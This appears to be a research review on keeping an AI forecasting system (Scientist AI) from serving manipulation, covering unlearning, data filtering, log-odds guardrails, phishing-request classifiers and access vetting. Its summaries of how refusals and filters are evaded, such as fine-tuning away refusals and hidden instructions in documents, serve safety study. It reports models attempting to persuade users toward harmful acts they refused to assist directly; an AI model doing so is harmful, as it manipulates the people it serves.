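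By itself, this recovery could mean that the model had learned the material again. An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, helps to distinguish relearning from the return of retained knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so it had evidently kept something useful that its outputs no longer showed.

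Lee and colleagues also trained a new network with random starting weights on the same English-only outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The new model learns from what the first model outputs, so it mostly doesn't pick up knowledge that unlearning has only hidden.

Distilling into a completely new network costs a lot of computation. A cheaper version damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs it by distillation:

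damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the network starts again from random weights. Larger values of α made the removal harder to reverse, but the repair then took more computation. At its strongest setting, the method matched perfect data filtering in the language and arithmetic tests with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. On a more realistic test with hazardous knowledge, it slowed relearning but lowered the model's general knowledge score by 4.88 percent on average. Lee and colleagues suspect they did not run the repair for long enough.

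How much hidden knowledge matters depends on whether the user can change the model's weights. Xu and colleagues found that only further training reliably restored knowledge that unlearning had hidden, so a user who can only send queries may be unable to extract a hidden strategy. Someone who downloads the model can extract it after a little fine-tuning.

Unlearning also needs a clear target. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing the influence of particular examples from removing everything those examples represent. If a developer removes two pictures of circles from a model's training, the model can still recognise circles because it has seen others. Likewise, removing one alarm company's calls would not remove what a model knows about closing a sale. To judge whether the broader kind of removal worked, a developer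 would want to compare the result with a model that had never seen any instance of the behaviour, but Triantafillou and colleagues note that it may be impossible to list every instance.

### A narrow model trained on generated data

Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest another way to produce a model without expertise in persuasion or hacking. In their Scientist AI design, the inference machine can learn entirely from examples generated by the world model. A developer who wants help with chemistry could generate only chemistry examples, so the inference machine would get no practice at predicting what a hesitant customer will do.

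An inference machine that has never practised on questions about people should be a weak persuader, just as someone who knows the rules of Go but has never played is a weak player. But the world model would still contain its theories of how people decide. Anyone with access to it could use it to generate examples about customers and train the missing skill, so the developer would have to keep the world model away from users.

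Nobody has tested the proposal on a Scientist AI. The distillation experiments offer some support, since a new network trained on another network's outputs did not learn the Korean that those outputs left out. But the experiments used small models, and Korean is easy to separate from English.

A chemistry model without knowledge of persuasion would lose almost nothing its users want. Deciding what to leave out is harder in medicine or economics, where good answers often depend on how patients or buyers will react. A narrow model that lacks this knowledge would be close to useless as a guardrail that has to estimate whether a message would manipulate its reader.

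### How far the biology results apply

O'Brien and colleagues ask why filtering worked for biology but had disappointing results for toxic text (rude or abusive language). Two other teams had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents. They doubt that it suits propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests, because a model can show these without precise knowledge.

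Persuasion doesn't fit either description well. Knowledge of which sales closing works on a hesitant customer is rarely as precise as the name of a gene, and it doesn't come from a small set of documents. Characters in novels flatter and threaten one another. Advertisements, therapy sessions, election coverage and messages between friends all record people trying to change someone's mind, and they often include the other person's response.

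A model may be able to learn from small traces of a subject in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A filter for documents about persuasion would miss the many short arguments between characters in novels.

The example of the two closings shows how thorough a filter might have to be. Under Scientist AI's prior, the better predictions from a ten-bit rule about closings outweigh the penalty for its length after about 214 calls. If the training data contain a million such calls, a filter that catches 99 percent leaves 10,000, well above that threshold. The filter would have to catch about 99.98 percent to stay below it. Ordinary training is less efficient than this ideal, but an imperfect filter will still remove a fact that appears in a few dozen papers more effectively than a regularity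 that recurs in every sales call.

Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11 percent of tokens in a balanced test, yet models trained with the filter learned very little medicine. This may be because medicine consists largely of separate facts, and a fact can become too rare to learn once most mentions of it are removed. But filtering became much less effective when the researchers added errors to the labels. They also warn that much larger models might learn a filtered subject from the few examples the filter misses.

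GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments remained accurate for studies published after its training data ended, so deleting reports of the studies from that data would not have removed its ability to forecast their results.

A related test filtered text about AI, another subject that turns up in many kinds of writing. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added generated examples of well-behaved AI to the models' training data. Also filtering out other discussion of AI improved the models only marginally, and the researchers judged the gain too small to justify the work and the risk of losing useful data. The test measured the models' behavior, not their knowledge, and filtering might have made more difference without the added examples.

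Developers would also have to decide what counts as persuasion. According to *Position* (2026), keyword filters can remove particular facts, but removing abstract concepts or viewpoints takes a trained model. A filter for persuasion would need such a model. If its builders were more suspicious of one party's leaflets than another's, a predictor trained on the filtered text would learn less about that party's arguments. The same paper warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship.

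Even a successful filter would be easier to get around for persuasion than for biology, where a shortage of good material might slow an attacker down. A useful set of sales principles fits into a prompt, and training material is free. For example, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) uses a dataset from Anthropic that records how much people agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. It pairs arguments for the same claim whose effects differed by more than two points, so that a model could learn to prefer the more persuasive one. Upworthy's headline tests are also public.

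### The size of the cost

One objection to removal is that it must damage the predictor's world model, which includes how people react. This is true in principle, because a predictor that cannot use a tactic loses the information the tactic carried. The loss can be tiny on average and still ruin the answers to some questions.

The table compares the two predictors from the coin-toss example, again with about 3,000 bits for a whole transcript.

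| | Uses the closing | Ignores the closing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a sale after the first closing | 30% | 20% |
| Forecast of a sale after the second closing | 10% | 20% |
| Expected loss on the reply | 0.675 bits | 0.722 bits |
| Expected loss on the whole transcript | 3,000 bits | 3,000.05 bits |
| Sales if a seller follows the forecasts | 30% | 20% |

The difference in loss over the whole transcript would be too small to notice, but a seller who relies on the second predictor does no better than one who tosses a coin.

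The gap between the two measures is even wider for weaker tactics. Suppose sellers use two tactics equally often, and they succeed with probabilities p + d and p − d. When d is small, ignoring the tactic costs approximately

d² / (2 × p × (1 − p) × ln 2) bits per reply.

The information lost, in bits, depends on the square of d, while a seller who always uses the better tactic succeeds more often by d than one who chooses at random. If the two closings succeeded 22 and 18 percent of the time, knowing which is better would raise the seller's success rate by 2 percentage points instead of 10, a fifth as much. The information lost would fall from 0.047 to 0.0018 bits, about one twenty-sixth as much.

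Average loss is therefore a poor guide to whether removal has worked. It might show no change even when the predictor has lost all its knowledge of closings, which could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that the filter did no harm. A slightly worse filter could leave most of that knowledge in place and produce practically the same average. Standard tests of general ability have a similar weakness, since few of their questions are about influence. If someone filtered out persuasion and reported that general scores had not fallen, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, the result would be weak evidence about the model's understanding of people.

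These calculations assume that the filter removes only the effect of the tactic. A real filter would remove whole documents or passages, including everything else in them. In the biology experiment, the strictest filter removed roughly one document in twelve to suppress a fairly narrow subject. A persuasion filter that was equally overbroad could remove much of the fiction, journalism and conversation from which a model learns about people in general.

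### Judging what people say

Removing this knowledge would mainly worsen the predictor's answers to questions about influence, some of which have good uses. A health service may want to know which letter will bring more people in for vaccination, or a parent whether a stranger's messages to their child look like grooming. Answering either question depends on knowing how messages affect people.

Questions about facts could suffer too, because much of the evidence for them consists of what interested people have said. Suppose there is an even chance that the alarm company's offer really ends on Friday. A seller always mentions the deadline if it is real. If it isn't, he invents one 60 percent of the time, because he knows that deadlines make customers hurry. After hearing him mention Friday, a predictor that knows this gives the deadline a probability of

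0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5 percent.

A predictor that doesn't account for motives to invent a deadline might assign only a 10 percent chance to someone claiming one when none exists, as an honest mistake. It would then put the probability that a claimed deadline is real at 91 percent. In Scientist AI, nearly all text enters the data as a record of who said what, so a predictor with this gap would tend to rate the claims of salespeople and propagandists as more likely to be true than they are.

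A predictor can learn how often sellers' deadlines turn out to be false without learning how much a deadline increases sales. The first kind of knowledge may be enough to judge whether a claim is true, but the two are hard to separate because the same documents often contain both. A consumer magazine that exposes false deadlines will usually explain why shops use them.

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) summarises an experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering toxic text out of a model's training data made the model less likely to produce such text, but also worse at identifying it and at generalising. If the same is true of manipulation, a model that has seen little of it would produce less of it but also fail to recognise more of it.

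In the medical experiment, by contrast, filtered models still recognised medical text. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to vocabulary. Medical terms rarely appear outside medicine, so they are unfamiliar to a filtered model. Toxic text uses words the model has seen in harmless contexts, so the words themselves don't stand out. Like toxic text, manipulation uses ordinary words, as in "I'm only telling you this because I care about you", which may or may not be sincere.

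Detecting manipulation also requires distinguishing it from honest persuasion, and a filter aimed at persuasion in general would remove both. The medical models were bad at making such distinctions within the removed subject. A filtered predictor might identify sales pitches but be unable to distinguish fair ones from unfair ones.

The analogy is limited because toxicity is mostly visible in the text, but manipulation can depend on facts outside it, such as whether a stated deadline is real or the listener is exhausted. Knowledge of those facts could make up for some missing knowledge of tactics. Developers could also give a filtered model definitions of common techniques, as Akbulut and colleagues did when they had a language model check conversations for eight of them. But that model's knowledge of persuasion was intact, so its performance doesn't show how well a filtered model would do.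 Labelled examples that help a model detect manipulation also show it how to manipulate.

### Keeping psychology and dropping the scripts

Developers might get a better balance by filtering out only operational material, such as scam playbooks, sales scripts and collections of tested fundraising letters, and keeping novels, conversations and general psychology. Much of the operational material is in documents that a classifier could probably recognise, so it is closer to the biology case.

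Removing the scripts would weaken conditioning on a skilled persuader. A prompt that names a famous fundraiser might produce an ordinary letter in the right tone. Removal might also reduce manipulation that nobody explicitly requested, such as the techniques that appeared in 8.8 percent of Gemini's replies when it was given only a goal.

Filtering would impair search less, because search needs only forecasts of reactions, and general knowledge of how people respond to guilt or flattery may be enough to make useful ones. Still, any loss of accuracy would be hard to offset by searching more candidates. In the earlier example, if filtering lowered the correlation between forecasts and true effects from 0.8 to 0.4, a search over 10,000 candidates would gain less than a search over 100 did before.

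Randomised message tests may be the most useful records to remove, because they are few, easy to identify, and the best evidence of a message's effects. Removing them would also harm honest users, since a health service choosing between two letters relies on the same kind of evidence.

Removing the scripts would do little to prevent the uses of AI with the best evidence of success. In the phishing trial with Claude and the simulated romance-baiting scam, researchers gave the model a strategy that people had written. A user could do the same with a filtered model. In political conversations, the AI's advantage over human debaters seems to have come mostly from the number of claims it made. To remove that advantage, a developer would have to delete what the model knows about housing, taxes and immigration.

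## Keeping the knowledge and refusing some queries

A developer can also keep the predictor's knowledge of people intact and control which answers users see. Forecasts then stay as accurate as the data allow, and the developer can change the rules later without retraining the model. But something has to check every answer against those rules before the user sees it.

### The guardrail rule

Scientist AI's guardrail compares what would happen if the system released an answer with what would happen if it withheld it. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues have the designer choose a harmful event H, and the Predictor Q estimates its probability in both cases. The guardrail then calculates

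increase = logit Q(H | c, do(release)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold)),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of a probability p, and c is the context, which can include earlier queries. A negative result counts as zero. The system withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α.

Suppose a user asks which of several messages a certain pensioner is most likely to answer. The Predictor puts the chance that someone defrauds her at 0.1 percent if the system withholds the answer and 0.3 percent if the system releases it. Releasing the answer raises the predicted log-odds of fraud from −6.91 to −5.81, an increase of 1.10, so a system with a threshold of 1 withholds it.

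A threshold of 1 lets the odds of harm rise by a factor of up to about 2.7, whatever they were to begin with. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 10 to 20 percent increases the risk far more than the answer about the pensioner does, but the system releases it because the log-odds rise by only 0.81. The simpler rule in the 2025 paper rejects an output if its estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. With a threshold of 1 percent, that rule would reject this answer and release the one about the pensioner.

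The 2026 rule effectively measures how much more harm would result from answering a query than from not answering it. A list of techniques from any sales manual would pass, because withholding it would prevent almost no harm. But the rule assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Someone who asks whether a caller is really from their bank may lose their savings if the system doesn't answer, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

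They also leave open how to choose H, which matters a great deal for fraud. If H is "someone in the country loses money to fraud this year", it is practically certain whatever the system answers. If H is "the user defrauds someone with this answer", its probability is zero when the system withholds the answer, and the log-odds of zero are infinite. The design avoids this by raising any probability below a small number ε to ε. With ε at 0.1 percent and α at 1, the system withholds an answer once the probability of harm passes about 0.27 percent, so this threshold depends on ε as much as on α.

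Manipulation is harder to specify than fraud because people disagree about what counts. The 2025 design estimates the risk that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a rule. The guardrail could therefore block a charity letter about one hungry child even if the letter is manipulative only on the strictest interpretation.

### What the guardrail has to know

A guardrail against manipulation needs the same knowledge of how people react that a manipulator wants, so a system with such a guardrail has to contain that knowledge.

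A user can exploit only what the system releases, and a guardrail releases only a decision about whether to show a forecast. The 2025 paper suggests running a second instance of Scientist AI to judge, without changing the first one's answer, whether showing it would do harm, for example by influencing an election. This works as long as users can't query the guardrail's model directly, though each refusal still reveals a little about what the model classifies as dangerous.

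Some filters may need much less knowledge, because recognising a request for a phishing email is easier than predicting whether the email would work. In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) built a dataset of 70,015 prompts, half of them requests for phishing web pages, emails, text messages or phone scripts. The five small classifiers they trained on it labelled between 95.5 and 98.3 percent of test prompts correctly.

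These results may be too favourable. Grok wrote the legitimate prompts and GPT-4o mini wrote most of the malicious ones, so the classifiers may have partly learned to tell the two models' styles apart. The labels also came mostly from a majority vote of five language models.

The same study shows that a model can classify a request as malicious and still comply with it. When asked to classify prompts, Microsoft's open model Phi-3 missed 0.8 percent of phishing requests, but when given such requests directly, it produced usable phishing material for 82 to 91.5 percent of them, depending on the channel. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend a separate filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the model.

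Refusals can have similar gaps when the request is for persuasion. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, asked models to argue for 600 claims, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to violence, with a simulated user who started out sceptical. Another model judged whether each reply attempted to persuade the user, not whether it succeeded. Many models often tried to persuade the user to commit harmful acts that they always refused to help with directly.

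Developers can reduce this behaviour, but the improvement may not last. FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the test, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts to persuade after it informed the companies. Its later retest, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. One advantage of a filter outside the model is that a company can keep it when replacing the model.

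### The same question from a clinic and a fraudster

A health service and a fraudster with a fake clinic can both ask which of two letters will get more people over seventy to book a vaccination.

Suppose one asker in 1,000 is a fraudster, and fraudsters succeed 10 percent of the time without the answer and 30 percent with it. The probability that a random asker succeeds at fraud is 0.01 percent if the system withholds the answer and 0.03 percent if it releases it. The log-odds again rise by 1.10, so a system with a threshold of 1 withholds the answer from everybody. The result would be the same if only one asker in a million were a fraudster, because the rule depends on the ratio between the two probabilities.

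If ε is 0.1 percent, however, both probabilities count as 0.1 percent, so the increase is zero and everyone gets the answer, including the fraudster. Either way, the guardrail treats the two askers alike, because nothing in the question distinguishes them. The rule also gives no weight to the illnesses that a better letter would prevent.

Knowing a user's purpose can help in deciding whether to refuse a query, but fraudsters can lie. Scientist AI would treat a stated purpose as a communication act, which is evidence of what the user said and not proof that it is true. An unsupported claim to work for a health service should therefore count for little, while proof of employment would count for more.

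Another approach is to assess the answer's safety instead of the asker's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to give the most useful safe answer, instead of either complying or refusing. In a controlled comparison, this training produced safer answers to dual-use prompts than refusal training did, and about equally safe answers to clearly benign or malicious prompts. GPT-5 also scored 9 percentage points higher than the older o3 on safety for dual-use prompts, though the two models differ in other ways too.

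This approach suits subjects where the model can leave out the dangerous details. A persuasive letter may have none, since the same sentences can invite people to a real clinic or a fake one. A forecasting service could instead predict only the average reactions of large groups, which is all the health service needs, and refuse to make predictions about named people. That would hinder fraud tailored to individuals, but phishing can succeed without tailoring, as in the large university trial, where a handful of templates worked on thousands of people.

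Models also apply such distinctions unreliably. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on matched prompts that described the same task with a benign, unclear or malicious purpose. Models that seemed safe on average behaved inconsistently across these versions, and some changed their response after a minor rewording.

### How many honest users a filter blocks

Most people who ask about others' reactions are honest, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly honest queries. The table shows invented figures for a million queries, of which 1,000 are malicious. The filter catches 95 percent of the malicious queries and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest.

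| | Malicious queries | Honest queries |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 19,980 |
| Answered | 50 | 979,020 |

Only 4.5 percent of the queries the filter blocks are malicious. If half of all queries were malicious, as in the GuardPhish collection, the figure would be 98 percent. A good score on such a balanced test therefore doesn't show how a filter would perform in a public service.

Mishra and colleagues' best classifier labelled 98.27 percent of prompts correctly. If it erred equally often on honest and malicious prompts, it would block about 17,000 of the 999,000 honest queries. The five language models that labelled the prompt collection wrongly flagged between 5 and 26 percent of honest prompts, and at those rates they would block roughly 54,000 to 259,000 queries. Many of the wrongly flagged prompts were defensive or educational, such as a request to explain how to recognise a fake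 web address. But the honest prompts in the collection were meant to resemble the malicious ones, so ordinary queries should cause fewer false alarms.

A second check can reduce the number of honest users turned away. If it had the same error rates as the first filter and its errors were independent, blocking only the queries that both flagged would stop about 900 malicious queries and only 400 honest ones. The gain would probably be smaller, because both checks would tend to misclassify the same questions about scams. A human reviewer might make different mistakes, but would have to read nearly 21,000 queries to find the 950 malicious ones.

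### When harmless answers add up

Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.3 would all stay below a per-answer threshold of 1. If the increases add up, the total is 3, which would raise a 0.1 percent probability of harm to about 2 percent.

The 2026 paper therefore sets a second limit on how much the whole deployment may raise the log-odds of harm, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest staying within this limit by dividing the permitted increase among the answers or keeping a running total. If a limit of 1 were divided equally among ten answers, each could raise the log-odds by 0.1.

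A running total would also affect honest users who ask many questions, such as a charity comparing two hundred versions of an appeal. The operator has to know which queries belong together, which is difficult when users are anonymous.

### Adversarial queries and agents

The safety theorem in the 2026 paper offers little protection against a single fraud, because it concerns harms that require many coordinated misjudgements. In one example, a mental-health chatbot can harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each only if the guardrail misjudges all 10,000 turns. If 1 percent of Predictors misjudged any given turn, and the errors were independent, the share that misjudged every turn would be 10^−20,000. A fraudster may need only one misjudged answer, and 1 percent of Predictors would make that error.

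Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries, which users design to get past the guardrail, from their guarantee. They expect the use of communication acts to give some protection, because the model would treat a document's hidden instruction to ignore the rules as evidence about its author, not as a command. This would not stop an attack on the training data or on the system that converts text into records.

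The paper also does not show that agents built on the Predictor are safe, and leaves that to future work. Such an agent could be a program that repeatedly asks the Predictor which offer to send a customer next. Bengio and colleagues require the software around the Predictor to make its choices by explicit, audited criteria, but someone who writes their own program can ignore this requirement. Withholding an answer may not be safe either, because the agent still has to do something next, so its designers would need to specify a cautious default action.

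### Who holds the model

How well refusal works depends on who controls the computer that runs the model.

| Type of access | What can limit strategy queries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Only gaps in the model's knowledge | Users can switch off filters and train away refusals |
| Public service | Guardrail, query limits and records of past queries | The operator knows little about who is asking |
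| Vetted users only | The same controls, plus proof of identity and purpose | Honest people without approval get no answers |

When a model's weights are public, a filter protects only against people who don't control the installation. A company that runs an open model for its staff can put one of the GuardPhish classifiers in front of it, but a fraudster with a private copy can run the model without the classifier.

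Vetting helps mainly by reducing the share of malicious users, which allows a more lenient filter. Suppose it cuts malicious queries from 1,000 in a million to 100. A filter that catches only 60 percent of them and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of honest queries would let 40 malicious queries through, compared with 50 in the public service. It would block about 1,000 honest queries instead of 19,980. These figures leave out honest users who never apply or whom the operator turns away, such as a small charity without the staff to complete the paperwork.

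An operator can combine the two arrangements by letting anyone ask whether a message they have received looks like a scam, but letting only approved organisations compare the predicted effects of messages they plan to send. Mishra and colleagues similarly give their data only to people whose requests they have verified.

Vetting is better at keeping out fraudsters than at preventing manipulation by lawful organisations. A political party or a debt collector can prove its identity and state a legal purpose, then use the forecasts to find the message that best exploits people's fears.
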